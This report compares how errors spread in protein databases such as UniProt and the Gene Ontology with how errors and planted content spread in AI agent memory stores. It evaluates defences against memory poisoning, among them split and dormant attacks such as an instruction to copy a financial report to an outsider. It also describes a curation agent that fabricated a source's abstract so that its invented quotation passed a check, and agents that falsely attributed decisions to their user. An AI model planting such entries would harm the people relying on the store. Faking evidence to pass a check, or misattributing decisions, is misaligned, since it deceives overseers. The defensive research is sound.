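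One such sentence suggested that a bacterial protein helps make lipopolysaccharides, which are part of the outer membrane of many bacteria. In the original entry, curators replaced the sentence with a caution that this had been an early belief. A second entry kept the old sentence for ten more releases, or three years.

The team judged 122 of the surviving sentences by hand. Some of these came from developing the method, so they also report a more systematic sample of 65, for which they sorted the sentences by length and took every hundredth one:

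| Judgement | 122 sentences | Systematic sample of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or out of date | 30% | 25% |
| Older wording, same meaning | 24% | 17% |
| Still accurate for that protein | 23% | 31% |
| Unclear | 11% | 20% |
| In too many entries to judge | 12% | 8% |

The first category includes sentences that merely lacked a detail curators had added to the original. The judgements were also partly subjective. When Bell and colleagues asked UniProt about three sentences, its staff agreed that two would now be incorrect and could not decide on the third.

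These results support premise 4, but they also show that errors in copies are not always permanent. Of the 16 sentences judged wrong in the systematic sample, 12 had disappeared from UniProt by 2012. The method can only find errors that someone has corrected or removed at least once, so it misses those that nobody has noticed.

Copies in another database are harder to follow. Bell and Lord extended the search to five more databases and found that most shared sentences occurred where one database officially draws on another. For instance, one sentence appeared in PRINTS, a database of patterns in protein sequences, in about 1999. InterPro, which combines several such databases, had it in one record in 2000 and in a second in 2008. Around then, the sentence disappeared from PRINTS but stayed in InterPro, so someone looking only at InterPro would see nothing unusual.

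Bell and Lord could not search for such cases systematically, because the databases publish their releases at different times. They also counted only exact matches, so they missed any copy with even one word changed. Exact matching would work much less well in agent stores, where language models reword nearly everything they save. Even a search that matched meaning well would miss a rule that an agent had derived from work influenced by the original error.

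### Looking for entries that don't fit

Goudey and colleagues propose treating the databases as a network in which each record is a point. A line joins two records if one was generated from the other, one supplied the other's annotation, or the two are similar. A program can then look for records that differ from their neighbours.

In one hypothetical example, six of eight very similar protein records name the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* as their source and two name humans, so the two are probably wrong. However, existing methods often flag a label only if it is rare among similar records, with a cutoff sometimes as low as 1%, and two out of eight is too common to be flagged. Adding less closely related proteins and records from other databases would give the program more to compare.

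Goudey and colleagues also suggest borrowing a technique from product recommendation systems, which estimate how far to trust a user from the other users connected to that person. A database could similarly calculate confidence in a record from the whole chain of earlier annotations, not just the nearest tested protein.

These are mostly proposals, and comparing neighbours finds an error only while the error is still rare. In the ureidoglycolate case, thousands of genes had the wrong assignment and only one of the seven databases, MetaCyc, had the right reactions, so a program might have flagged the correct records instead.

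Whoever finds a wrong record also has to work out which other records depend on it. Goudey and colleagues list common types of error and methods for dealing with them. The only type with no method listed is staleness, their term for when a record stays the same after its source has changed.

### Recording what each entry rests on

In 1979, Jon Doyle described truth maintenance systems, which can carry a correction to the beliefs that depend on it. *PACMI* (2026), which applies the idea to agent memory, explains that such a system records the reasons for each belief. When a reason fails, the system reconsiders every belief that depends on it.

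An agent handling invoices for a small firm might have these six entries:

| Entry | Content | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brook belongs to Harlow. | A web page |
| 2 | Harlow's companies pay from its Leeds office after 60 days. | Harlow's guide for suppliers |
| 3 | Brook wants its invoices sent to Leeds. | An email from Brook |
| 4 | Send Brook's invoices to Leeds. | Entries 1 and 2 together, or entry 3 alone |
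| 5 | Brook pays after 60 days. | Entries 1 and 2 together |
| 6 | Brook will pay its March invoice in May. | Entry 5 |

The agent then discovers that the web page was about a different company called Brook, so it withdraws entry 1. The system looks for entries that list entry 1 as a reason and finds entries 4 and 5. Entry 4 has lost one set of reasons but still has Brook's email, so it stays. Entry 5 has no other support, so the system withdraws it, and then withdraws entry 6, whose only reason was entry 5. Entries 2 and 3 never depended on the web page, so they don't change.

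A text search for "Harlow" would have missed entries 5 and 6, because neither contains the name. Deleting every entry that had ever relied on entry 1 would have removed them, but also entry 4, which is correct. A truth maintenance system also relabels withdrawn entries instead of erasing them, so it can restore them if the agent later learns that Brook does belong to Harlow.

The second reason for entry 4 helps only if it doesn't depend on entry 4 itself. If the agent had written entry 3 after reading entry 4, the two entries would support each other without any evidence for either. This is roughly what happened with ureidoglycolate, where the databases relied on the structure paper for a reaction that the paper had taken from the databases. Complete records would have shown that the support was circular.

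Dependency records could help greatly with errors that are hard to expose. In the earlier example, each use of an error copies it 5% of the time and exposes it 1% of the time. If readers remove only the entry they find to be wrong, the error has an 80% chance of never dying out, even in this simple model. If dependency records let them trace the error to its origin and withdraw everything derived from it, the first discovery removes the original entry and all its copies, of which there are five on average by then.

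### Where the reasons come from

Withdrawing the entries that depend on an error works only if the recorded reasons for those entries are right. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) points out that researchers long ago settled how to do this when the reasons are correct, though finding the smallest set of deletions can still take an impractical amount of computation. The harder problem is that a language model's account of why it wrote something may be wrong.

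*MemShift* (2026) describes a log of what an agent read as only an approximation of what its conclusion depends on. An agent might read twenty entries and use two, so withdrawing any of the other eighteen would cast doubt on a sound conclusion. It may also have relied on something from its training that appears in no entry. According to *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), mistakes about dependencies can lead a system to miss necessary revisions or make needless ones.

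*Keep Your Receipts* tests whether a piece of evidence was a reason for an entry by removing the evidence and rerunning the same program on what remains. If the program still writes the entry, the entry did not need that evidence. Asking another model whether the evidence supports the entry would not test this, because evidence can support a conclusion that the program would have reached without it.

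People supplied the links in PACMI's tests, but some systems try to infer them. *TRACE* (2026) has a model propose entries that a new observation might invalidate, then checks each against the original observations. For example, a conversation about train travel does not cancel an existing itinerary, but a change of destination can make an earlier recommendation useless. The method may still miss a dependency because both steps rely on a model's judgement.

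Good records would also help with entries that were accurate until something else changed, the subject of *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026). If Harlow shortened its payment period to 30 days, for example, entry 5 would become wrong even though the agent had read everything correctly.

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) notes that a changed premise may affect plans in projects other than the one where someone notices the change, and recommends keeping a list of failed checks so that unfinished repairs are not forgotten. Xiao and colleagues' repair experiment showed a similar need, on a smaller scale, to correct an error in more than one place, since correcting the memory worked much better when they also corrected the current conversation.

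### A decision that nobody made

A recorded reason can be false from the start. Philip Ward runs a group of agents that share a store of documents for later work. In *The decision was mine, except I never made it* (2026), he describes reading one agent's reasoning as it worked and seeing something close to "Phil decided I need to do it this way." Ward had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. The agent could trace the statement only to a document that an earlier agent had written. After Ward objected, the agent corrected the document and changed course.

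Ward says this has happened several times. The system raised no alarm, and Ward noticed only by reading along, which the system is supposed to make unnecessary. Ward cannot say how many other cases went unnoticed.

Ward's explanation is that models tend to describe joint work in phrases such as "we decided" or "you approved", and a later agent takes them literally. An agent might question an ordinary note that looks out of date, but it defers to one that attributes a decision to a person. This is one user's interpretation, not an experimental result, but it is plausible because developers train agents to follow users' decisions.

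The false attribution would also get past a simple truth maintenance system. Such a system normally accepts a user's decision without further justification, so it would have nothing to check, and everything based on the decision would appear well supported. The record needs to point to the message in which the user made the decision. In Ward's case, a search for that message would have found nothing.

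## Curation remedies in protein databases and what they achieved

Protein databases usually record the support for an annotation with an evidence code. These codes do not stop errors from spreading, so the databases also limit what curators and software may copy, and they can correct many records at once.

### Evidence codes

Every annotation in the Gene Ontology (GO) has an evidence code. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO evidence codes* sorts the codes into six categories. These four kinds of support matter most for copying:

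| Support | How the annotation arises | Traceable to an experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment (several codes) | A curator reads a paper that tested the protein | Yes, directly |
| Family tree (IBA) | A curator infers an ancestor's function from its tested descendants and passes it to the others | Yes |
| Similar sequence (ISS) | A curator judges that the protein resembles another | Yes, if the annotation names the other protein |
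| Electronic (IEA) | Software assigns it, and nobody reviews it individually | Generally not |

Evidence codes address premise 2, that readers cannot tell derived entries from those with direct evidence. They stop errors from being copied onward only if people and software then decline to copy from weakly supported annotations. *Detecting Gene Ontology misannotations using taxon-specific rate ratio comparisons* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that 99% of GO annotations were electronic in June 2019, so a reader who excluded them all would have little left to use. The codes would be more useful if they also separated good inferences from bad ones.

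### Whether the codes predict accuracy

Wei and colleagues compared two releases of UniProt's GO annotations, from November 2018 and June 2019. By the second release, new experiments had confirmed 9,773 annotations from the first, and curators had marked another 750 as refuted, an error rate of about 7% among these 10,523 annotations. The rate was close to zero for annotations that already had experimental support, 5% for electronic annotations, and 31% for IBA annotations.

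The codes therefore separate experiments from inferences, but human involvement is a poor guide to which inferences are reliable. *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations* (Škunca, Altenhoff and Dessimoz, 2012) had already found that electronic annotations were about as reliable as those that curators inferred without experiments. After seeing the Michigan results, neXtProt, a database of human proteins, decided to downgrade its IBA annotations from "Gold" to "Silver".

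These rates cover only annotations that someone has tested. Researchers publish fewer negative results than positive ones, so the true rate is probably above 7%. Curators also tend to record a refutation only where earlier papers or software had suggested the function, and a vague annotation is easier to confirm than a precise one. Either could distort the gap between IBA and electronic annotations.

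Wei and colleagues also looked for errors directly, by comparing how common each GO term is in different groups of organisms. If *P<sub>t</sub>* is the share of annotated proteins in group *t* that have the term, they calculated

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\min_t P_t}{\max_t P_t}$$

A very low ratio suggests that the term does not belong in the group where it is rare. For instance, 35% of fungal proteins had the term "nucleus", but so did 6 of 19,922 bacterial proteins, even though bacteria have no nucleus. Rare annotations can be right, so the researchers checked each term with a ratio below 0.1 by hand. In the 2018 annotations of 20 well-studied species, they confirmed 250 probable errors, including 140 IBA and 93 electronic annotations. None of these were among the 750 annotations that curators had marked as refuted, so each method finds errors that the other misses.

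### Copying only from tested proteins

The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Inferred from Sequence or structural Similarity (ISS)*, last reviewed in 2018, requires a curator who annotates a protein by similarity to name the gene product it resembles, to ensure that experimental evidence exists for that product. The Consortium's *Inferred from Sequence Orthology (ISO)* sets the same requirement for orthologues, the counterparts of one gene in different species. Curators who follow these rules do not base one inferred annotation on another, so each inferred annotation is one step from an experiment.

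Copying only from experimentally tested proteins is valuable because experiments are scarce. *Empowering biological knowledgebases* (Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1.2 million experimentally supported GO annotations underlie more than a billion inferred ones. In the copying model, with that ratio and the earlier error rates of 5% per copy and 1% for direct evidence, the share of wrong annotations would approach 98% if software copied from any entry. It would settle at about 6% if software copied only from tested proteins, or about 16% if having to use less similar proteins tripled the copying errors.

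Not all annotations follow the rule. The Gene Ontology Consortium did not always require a named source, so older annotations may lack one. The automatic checks in its *gorule report* flag about 6,900 similarity-based annotations that name no gene product and seven that name the protein itself as their source. The rule applies to curators, not software, although one of the main automatic methods does copy experimental annotations directly to orthologues. The rule's main drawback is lower coverage, since a protein without a tested relative gets no annotation this way.

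Such a rule cannot prevent errors like those in IBA annotations, which had the highest error rate even though each one traces back to experiments. For example, experiments had linked six versions of the DNA-repair enzyme uracil-DNA glycosylase, from three animals, two fungi and a plant, to the nucleus and to mitochondria. The plant version sits among the bacterial ones on the enzyme's family tree, so the most recent common ancestor of the six was the ancestor of the whole family. The curators' method therefore assigned both locations to all its descendants, including bacteria, which have neither structure.

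Wei and colleagues think the tree was probably correct and the curators inferred more from it than it supported. Across all species, Wei's team found 453 probable errors involving just these two locations.

### Expiry dates and automatic checks

Electronic annotations can remain in a database after the data behind them is gone. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Annotation Rule Engine (Archived)* describes a check that removed any electronic annotation more than a year old. The Consortium's newer checks use the same limit and flag 6,442 annotations that exceed it in a file for the malaria parasite and at least 10,000 in one for the yeast *Candida*.

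When annotations expire, a database has to run its software again to replace them, so the replacements draw on the current version of each source. This takes little besides computing, but it corrects an error only if the sources or the software have improved. Between the two releases that Wei and colleagues compared, about 7% of electronic annotations disappeared, compared with about 2% of the rest. Many of these were removed for technical reasons, and at most 16 of the 93 electronic errors disappeared. However, the releases were only seven months apart, so many of the electronic annotations had not yet reached the age limit.

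Other checks compare annotations with basic biology. Deegan, Dimmer and Mungall (2010), in *Formalization of taxon-based constraints to detect inconsistencies in annotation and ontology development*, specified which organisms certain GO terms can apply to. Lactation, for example, occurs only in mammals. According to *Understanding how and why the Gene Ontology and its annotations evolve*, the first use of these limits found and corrected about 1.6 million wrong annotations, which is strong evidence that the check works. It can also find an error that appears in every copy of an annotation.

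The effort goes into writing the limits, and Wei and colleagues found that only 2.4% of GO terms had them. Some annotations also violated limits that already existed. The Consortium now flags about 5,900 annotations in its report as unsuitable for their species, three quarters of them inferred from family trees. Another check filters out annotations that cite retracted papers, and it found four.

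### When the experiments disagree

Copying information from tested proteins works only if the tests were right. *Expert curation in UniProtKB* (Poux, Magrane and colleagues, 2014) describes how UniProt's curators handled conflicting evidence about SIRT5, a human enzyme. An early laboratory test indicated that SIRT5 removes small chemical tags called acetyl groups from other proteins, as several of its relatives do. Later work in mice showed that it activates CPS1, an enzyme that helps the body dispose of ammonia. The researchers concluded, without showing it, that SIRT5 did this by removing acetyl groups, and biologists accepted the claim for years.

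In late 2011, two studies found that SIRT5 is much better at removing two other tags, malonyl and succinyl groups. Further work showed that succinyl groups build up in mice without SIRT5 while acetyl levels stay the same. UniProt's curators recorded the new activities and kept the old claim, but added that the old activity may not occur in living organisms. They also put a "CAUTION" warning in the entry for mouse CPS1. In GO, they marked the old function with the qualifier NOT, which is meant for functions that readers might expect from earlier papers or automatic methods.

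Later curators can see from the NOT label and the warnings that someone has already considered the claim. If the curators had deleted it instead, someone could have read the old papers and added it again. This was a real risk because new papers continued to report the acetyl-removing activity based on indirect or test-tube evidence.

Trained biologists must read papers in full to do this work, but a few papers can improve many entries. Based on three publications, the curators reannotated the human and mouse proteins, annotated a related protein in the malaria parasite, and added the newly discovered tags to 28 entries.

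Curators also rely on other scientists to report errors. Poux and colleagues say UniProt gives such reports priority. They dispute part of Percudani and colleagues' account of the ureidoglycolate error, saying that UniProt received no feedback from Percudani's group before its paper appeared.

### One rule for a whole family

The curators then turned what they had learned about SIRT5 into a rule for UniRule, UniProt's system for annotating families of proteins. The rule added the new information to more than 3,000 entries in TrEMBL, the unreviewed part of UniProt. A family profile first determines whether a protein belongs to SIRT5's subfamily, so the rule does not apply to SIRT5's more distant relatives. Further conditions determine which annotations the protein receives.

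A profile lets curators set a separate cut-off for each protein family, since a score that is high enough for one family may be far too low for another. Schnoes and colleagues used such cut-offs in their tests, and later experiments almost always confirmed the results. But a strict cut-off can exclude unusual members of a family, and curators can't set one well for a family that hasn't been studied.

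The further conditions guard against overprediction, the most common error that Schnoes and colleagues found, in which a protein is assigned a more specific function than the evidence supports. The malaria parasite's version of SIRT5 lacks the amino acids that bind malonyl and succinyl groups, and it removes longer fatty groups instead. The rule assigns the two specific activities only to proteins that have those amino acids. It labels the others "deacylases", a broader term that covers all these reactions. Poux and colleagues' count of 3,000 entries measures the rule's coverage but not the accuracy of the annotations.

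Entries annotated this way depend on the rule and not on one another, so curators can update them all by changing the rule and rerunning it. Premise 4 is false for these annotations within UniProt. But a mistake in a rule can also reach thousands of entries. On a smaller scale, one reading of the glycosylase family tree led to the wrong locations being assigned to proteins from at least three species of bacteria.

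Central methods may also make errors easier to remove. By June 2019, 47 of the 140 IBA errors had been removed, compared with 16 of the other 110. Most errors in both groups remained, and corrections did not always reach other databases. After curators corrected the *E. coli* glycosylase annotation, the wrong locations remained in EcoCyc, a separate database about that bacterium.

### A reviewed part kept separate

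UniProt also separates entries that curators have reviewed, which are in Swiss-Prot, from those that only software has annotated, which are in TrEMBL. Anyone who copies only from Swiss-Prot avoids the chains of copies in TrEMBL. The evidence for this remedy is relatively strong, since Schnoes and colleagues found almost no errors in Swiss-Prot for most of the enzyme families they checked. But mistakes that remain in a trusted source can spread widely, as the ureidoglycolate error did.

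Requiring review keeps a collection small. The January 2026 release of UniProt (2026) had 574,627 reviewed and 202,556,314 unreviewed entries, or about 350 unreviewed entries for every reviewed one. The ratio had fallen from about 440 two years earlier, mainly because UniProt removed unreviewed entries.

UniProt (2025) had announced that from this release it would keep unreviewed proteins only if they belonged to a reference proteome (a set of proteins chosen to represent a species) or had important data such as an experimental annotation or a known structure. The total was still well above the 141 million entries that Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder had found marked to stay.

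By November 2026, Swiss-Prot had grown to 576,073 entries (UniProt, 2026), 1,446 more than in January. At this pace, reviewing all the unreviewed entries would take about 100,000 years. Existing entries also need updating. The November release revised the annotations of 506,048 entries, though software must have made most of those changes.

### Slow curation, misread labels and vague functions

Wood and colleagues estimate that there are roughly 100 to 200 full-time professional curators worldwide. Curators don't have to review each of the 200 million proteins individually, because one rule can cover thousands of entries. They also don't have to read every paper. Wood and colleagues cite a finding that at most 2% to 3% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, are suitable for UniProt. They consider the remaining work achievable, but only with help from computers.

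Good labels also fail if users ignore or misunderstand them. Poux and colleagues describe a study that used experimental GO annotations to compare genes in mice and humans, and concluded that related genes within one species are more alike in function than corresponding genes in the two species. Another group later showed that the differences reflected which experiments biologists tend to do on each animal. The mistake was to treat a missing annotation as a missing function, which could have happened even if all the annotations were correct.

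UniProt lists 66.9% of Swiss-Prot's entries as "inferred from homology" and 21.2% as having evidence at the protein level. These labels describe the evidence that a protein exists, not the evidence for its function, so someone looking for tested functions could easily use them by mistake.

Cautious annotations can be too vague to be useful. A biologist who wants to know which chemical group an enzyme removes learns little from "deacylase". The Gene Ontology Consortium has a rule against terms too general to be informative, and its checks flag more than 20,000 annotations that use them. Still, being too vague is usually a safer mistake than being wrong, because a curator can make a vague annotation more precise when new evidence arrives, without first having to discover an error.

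### Language models as assistants

UniProt has used language models to reduce the number of unnamed proteins. The International Society for Biocuration's *Biocuration Insights* lists naming by Google's ProtNLM model among UniProt's methods, but cautions that curators need to validate such predictions. UniProt could replace many of these names at once by running a better model. Fixing the names in a single protein family would be harder than when a rule assigns them, because there is no rule to edit and no source record to correct.

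Wood and colleagues propose using AI earlier in the process, to find relevant papers, identify the genes and proteins in them, extract findings and draft summaries. Curators would judge the results. They also call for shared test sets and common guidelines, partly because errors could spread.

A mistake in an experimental annotation could reach many entries, since each one supports more than 800 inferred annotations on average. Wei and colleagues cite low error rates, 1.4% and 1.8%, for annotations that human curators at two databases took from experimental papers.

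### Agents that must pass fixed checks

The Monarch Initiative, which brings together data on genes and diseases, uses agents to write and improve entries on more than 1,600 disorders in its Disorder Mechanisms Knowledge Base (DisMech). The agents use the coding programs Claude Code and Codex. *Agentic Biomedical Curation*, which describes the design, argues that people should write the rules that entries must meet rather than approve every entry, because people asked to do that end up approving work they haven't checked.

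DisMech applies three checks, none of which uses a language model:

1. **Format:** The entry must have the required fields and permitted values.
2. **Terms:** Each medical term's code must exist in the official vocabulary and match its official name. An agent that gives the code for "Muscle weakness" the name "Hypotonia" fails.
3. **Quotations:** Any passage quoted as evidence must appear word for word in a stored copy of the cited source.

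The third check catches invented and paraphrased quotations, which a person skimming the entry could easily miss. But one agent supplied a plausible quotation that was not in the stored copy. Instructed to resolve the failed check, it wrote a false copy of the paper's abstract that contained the quotation, and the entry then passed all three checks.

DisMech's rules now require agents to fetch copies of sources with a program and never to write them by hand. Another check looks for signs of fake copies, but a well-made fake could still pass. The designers plan to download the sources again and compare them with the stored copies.

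An accurately copied quotation may still be irrelevant to the DisMech entry it is meant to support. Some existing entries also lack complete evidence. DisMech accepts quotations from other curated databases, such as the rare-disease database Orphanet, so an error there could pass every check. A language model reviews each change for problems of meaning, but its comments cannot block an entry, and some changes need no human approval.

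The designers plan to measure how many errors each check catches by switching the checks off in controlled tests and by examining the project's past changes. They have not done this yet, so the accuracy of the resulting entries is unknown.

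## Which remedies work for agent stores

Protein curators review entries, label the evidence, restrict what software may copy and correct many records at once. Agent stores can use versions of all these remedies, but they also face attackers, who can rewrite the text they plant until it passes a check.

A measure can act before an agent writes an entry, in the entry itself, when another agent reads it, or during later upkeep:

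| When it acts | Measure for agents | Counterpart in protein curation | Evidence on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before writing | Check each proposed entry | Expert review; automatic checks in the Gene Ontology | Tested |
| Before writing | Save only work that turned out well | Preference for experimental results | Tested |
| Before writing | Ban on citing derived pages | Copying only from tested proteins | Analogy and related experiments |
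| In the entry | Source, author and date | Source labels in UniProt | Tested only inside larger systems |
| In the entry | Kind of evidence | Evidence codes | Mostly analogy |
| In the entry | The entries it rests on | The named source protein | Tested |
| At reading | Warning that another agent wrote the text | "CAUTION" notes in UniProt | One vendor's test |
| At reading | Trust scores | neXtProt's "Gold" and "Silver" | Tested |
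| At reading | Facts kept apart from instructions | None | Tested in part |
| Upkeep | Expiry | One-year limit on electronic annotations | Mostly analogy |
| Upkeep | Audit against original sources | Curators' rereading of papers | Tested only with other measures |
| Upkeep | Rollback and deletion of lineages | Changing a UniRule rule and rerunning it | Tested |

### Checks before an entry goes in

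An admission check determines whether a proposed entry may enter the store. A curator does this check in Swiss-Prot, but in an agent store a program or a second language model has to do it, often thousands of times a day.

The broadest comparison of such checks is *MemPoison*, which tried twelve defences on ten models with 1,227 cases of planted content. Some cases used a single false entry, such as a new address for deploying software that belonged to the attacker. Others split the falsehood into harmless-looking parts: the company has two environments, the new one is faster, and here is its address. A third kind stayed dormant until a particular task came up, such as an instruction to copy the end-of-month financial report to an outsider. These are the shares of cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted:

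| Defence | Single entry | Split | Dormant | All cases | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 63% | 94.4% |
| Less weight for unreliable sources at reading | 44% | 17% | 72% | 52% | 94.0% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 41% | 20% | 54% | 43% | 94.0% |
| Consistency check before writing | 5% | 23% | 28% | 20% | 93.7% |
| Language model as judge before writing | 12% | 22% | 19% | 18% | 93.8% |
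| Source weighting, filter and consistency check together | 4% | 12% | 14% | 11% | 93.8% |

Checking each entry before writing it to the store works well when the falsehood is visible in a single entry. It works less well when the harm depends on what the agent retrieves later, because the check evaluates each entry separately. An attacker can exploit this by splitting a falsehood across entries, but nobody deliberately splits an honest mistake. However, a consistency check can catch an honest mistake only if it contradicts something the agent already knows.

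The last column is a rough guide to false alarms, since a defence that rejected many good entries would lower accuracy even without an attack. Most defences lowered accuracy by about a point or less. The exception was a standard filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability, which cut accuracy to 61%. Trust thresholds can also reject good entries. In tests on health-records agents, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) found that a badly set threshold either blocked every entry or let subtle attacks through.

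Even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them, because most text is harmless. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If ten documents in 10,000 are poisoned, it flags nine or ten of them along with about 500 harmless ones, and someone has to separate the two.

The attacks in *MemPoison* came from a fixed set, so the 11% in the last row may be too low for an attacker who adapts. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested attackers who revised their text. Protective instructions in the agent's prompt helped some models a good deal but were unreliable with other models and against these attackers. Detectors that read a model's internal activity looked more promising, and rated a poisoned document as more suspicious than a harmless one more than 95% of the time.

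Dash and colleagues recommend starting with a simpler remedy, a precise rule about what the agent may store. If an assistant may save a user's food preferences but never a payment address, an attacker has less to exploit, however well they write their text.

An agent can also select entries by outcome, which was the best rule in Xiong and colleagues' experiments when the researchers knew the right answers.

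### Drafts that other agents cannot see

Most memory systems treat a new entry as true from the moment an agent saves it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, borrow a practice from ordinary databases and hold each new entry back as a draft. Suppose a support agent looks up an order and notes that the customer is due a refund. Other agents can't see the note until it passes four checks:

1. The writer is confident enough, or the source has enough authority.
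2. The entry is valid at the current date.
3. It does not conflict with an existing entry. If it does, the newer or more authoritative one wins, and a tie goes to a person.
4. None of the entries it rests on is about to be withdrawn.

The agent also can't pay the refund while the note is still a draft. If the lookup later turns out to be wrong, the system withdraws the note and everything derived from it. It records any refund already paid as damage it could not undo.

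Li and colleagues compared MemTX with eight alternatives on 90 short tasks. They included 30 tasks with no trap so that a system could not score well by refusing everything. MemTX completed between 76% and 96% of the tasks, depending on the model. It came first with four of the five models and tied the best alternative with GPT-5.5, the strongest model. In another 24 cases, which involved refunds, it was the only method that never led to an irreversible action based on a wrong value. It used up to 14% more tokens than the alternatives and took about as long. The researchers designed the tasks around the failures that MemTX is meant to prevent, so its lead would probably be smaller in ordinary work.

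The first check, a threshold on the writer's stated confidence, contributed little. When Li and colleagues lowered the threshold in scripted tests until it rejected nothing, none of the safety results changed, so stated confidence is a poor substitute for evidence.

Every method failed with every model on one group of harder tasks. In these tasks, an agent copied private information into a shared summary without naming the source entry, then acted on the summary. The system had no link from the summary to the original entry, so it could not apply the original's restrictions. In another group, the system correctly rejected an outdated entry, but the agent submitted it again. The resubmitted entry no longer counted as late, and with three of the five models, every method let it through.

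### What to record in the entry

A useful entry records its source, author, date, the kind of evidence behind it and the other entries it depends on. Research on agents has mostly produced logs of who did what. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that 153 of 435 works dealt with provenance, but few kept it in a form that systems could use to delete or roll back derived entries. It found the least work on preserving provenance when agents condense their notes, which is when provenance is most likely to be lost.

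The undeclared copies in Li and colleagues' tests suggest that the system, not the agent, should record what each entry is based on. *MAP-Graph* (2026) automatically attaches to each new memory the identifiers of every memory the agent had retrieved and every source it could see. *MemLineage* (2026) adds a cryptographic signature to each entry, so that nobody can change its history without detection, and blocks sensitive actions based on text derived from an untrusted source.

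Recording everything the writer saw produces many irrelevant links, but guessing which entries it used can miss relevant ones. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) measured the effect of these misses. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations that a model then condensed into memories. Later they deleted the original messages and every memory linked to them. Nothing of the secrets remained when they had linked each memory to everything the model had read, but the topics of 13 could still be found when they had linked each memory only to the three most similar texts.

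An entry with a recorded source can still be false or out of date. In an example from *TRACE*, a genuine booking confirmation remains traceable after someone cancels the booking. *MemShift* therefore stores the version of each source with the memory derived from it, so that a change in the source marks the memory as out of date. This would address a weakness Goudey and colleagues found in GenBank, where millions of annotations cite records that no longer exist. Repairing an outdated memory is a separate step.

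Provenance records can also be false. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) checks entries when an agent writes them, retrieves them, promotes them to longer-term use or passes them to another agent, but all four checks depend on accurate provenance records. An attacker who forges the records may get past the checks.

An agent could label each entry with the kind of evidence behind it, such as "the user said this", "I inferred this" or "the command ran and worked". The case for these labels rests mostly on the analogy with evidence codes. The closest test is Kwon's, in which models wrongly approved far fewer requests when a claim included the word "probably". So models can respond to a sign of doubt if it is still in the text they read.

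### Warnings and trust at reading

A store can add a warning to all the text it returns. Argha's conference abstract *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default* describes a notice that another agent wrote the text and that it may be out of date. In tests at Arcade.dev, the software company where Argha works, such warnings reduced one class of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. This is a vendor's own result, and the abstract doesn't name the models or give the number of trials. Argha adds that some kinds of attack remain unsolved.

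Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* calls the same result "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary", which seems right. A warning is worth having because it adds only a few dozen tokens, but a third of the contamination still got through. Warnings can work better in some settings. In an earlier experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a short warning stopped nearly all the spread of planted ideas.

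Trust scores rank entries by the reliability of their source. In *MemPoison*, this lowered the success rate of split attacks from 52% to 17%, because those attacks work only if the agent retrieves all their parts together. It made almost no difference to single false entries. A source's score cannot reveal when a usually reliable source is wrong, as with the ureidoglycolate error that persisted for a long time in Swiss-Prot.

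A-MemGuard, one of the best-known defences, relies on agreement between entries. It has a model reason from each retrieved record separately, then treats a record that leads somewhere different from the rest as suspect. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that it stops more than 95% of attacks and lowers throughput by about 15%. Later work has found several weaknesses:

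- It fails when an attacker floods the store with consistent false entries, which then become the majority, according to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026).
- It has nothing to compare when the agent retrieves a single record, so the version in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check in that case.
- It does not suit memories made up of plain facts, which contain no reasoning to compare, as *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out.
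- Its separate store for rejected records takes extra space and can leave gaps in the agent's reasoning, according to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026).

Three of these four papers propose rival defences, which is a motive for finding fault. But the first weakness would also apply to honest errors. If four pages have copied an error from a fifth, a check based on agreement would reject a sixth page that is correct. The check needs to count independent sources, which it can do only if the entries record their sources.

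Separating facts from instructions means that stored text may inform an agent's decision but never authorise one. Protein databases have no counterpart to this remedy, because their users don't treat annotations as commands. A filter in *MemPoison* that looks for injected commands cut attackers' success rate from 63% to 28%. Dash and colleagues' tests of detectors showed that such filters often miss planted facts. Limits on actions, like those in *MemLineage* and MemTX, don't depend on recognising planted text. They protect payments and emails, but they don't stop an agent from writing a wrong report.

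### The Error Book

Checking entries one at a time treats each error as a separate accident. Ming, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval as Reasoning*, present a wiki system that also looks for errors that keep coming back. The system, called LLM-Wiki, follows Karpathy's design, and an agent answers questions by searching the pages and following the links between them. Its Error Book is a file of recurring faults, each of which goes through five stages:

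1. **Discover:** After each batch of documents, a program looks for broken links, missing sections and badly formed references. A language model looks for claims without support in the cited source and for contradictions between pages.
2. **Attribute:** The system identifies a cause. For example, the model linked to a page without checking that it existed.
3. **Constrain:** It turns the cause into a rule in plain language, such as never to link to a page missing from the index.
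4. **Inject:** It adds all open rules to the instructions for writing later pages.
5. **Verify and close:** Every ten batches, it rechecks the faulty pages and closes the case if the error has gone.

The system also repairs existing pages. A program fixes broken links and index errors after every batch, and a language model periodically deals with errors of meaning. This resembles UniRule, where UniProt's curators improve thousands of entries by changing a rule, except that a model writes the rules in the Error Book.

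Ming and colleagues tested the system on 500 questions from each of three collections that require combining several facts. The scores measure how closely the words of the answers match the correct ones, out of 100:

| Version | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83.9 | 73.9 | 91.1 |
| No Error Book | 80.1 | 69.9 | 87.7 |
| No wiki, only plain passages | 77.8 | 66.9 | 84.4 |

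Removing the Error Book lowered scores by 3.4 to 4.0 points, at least half of the wiki's advantage over plain passages. Without that upkeep, the wiki would have been only a little better than the passages alone.

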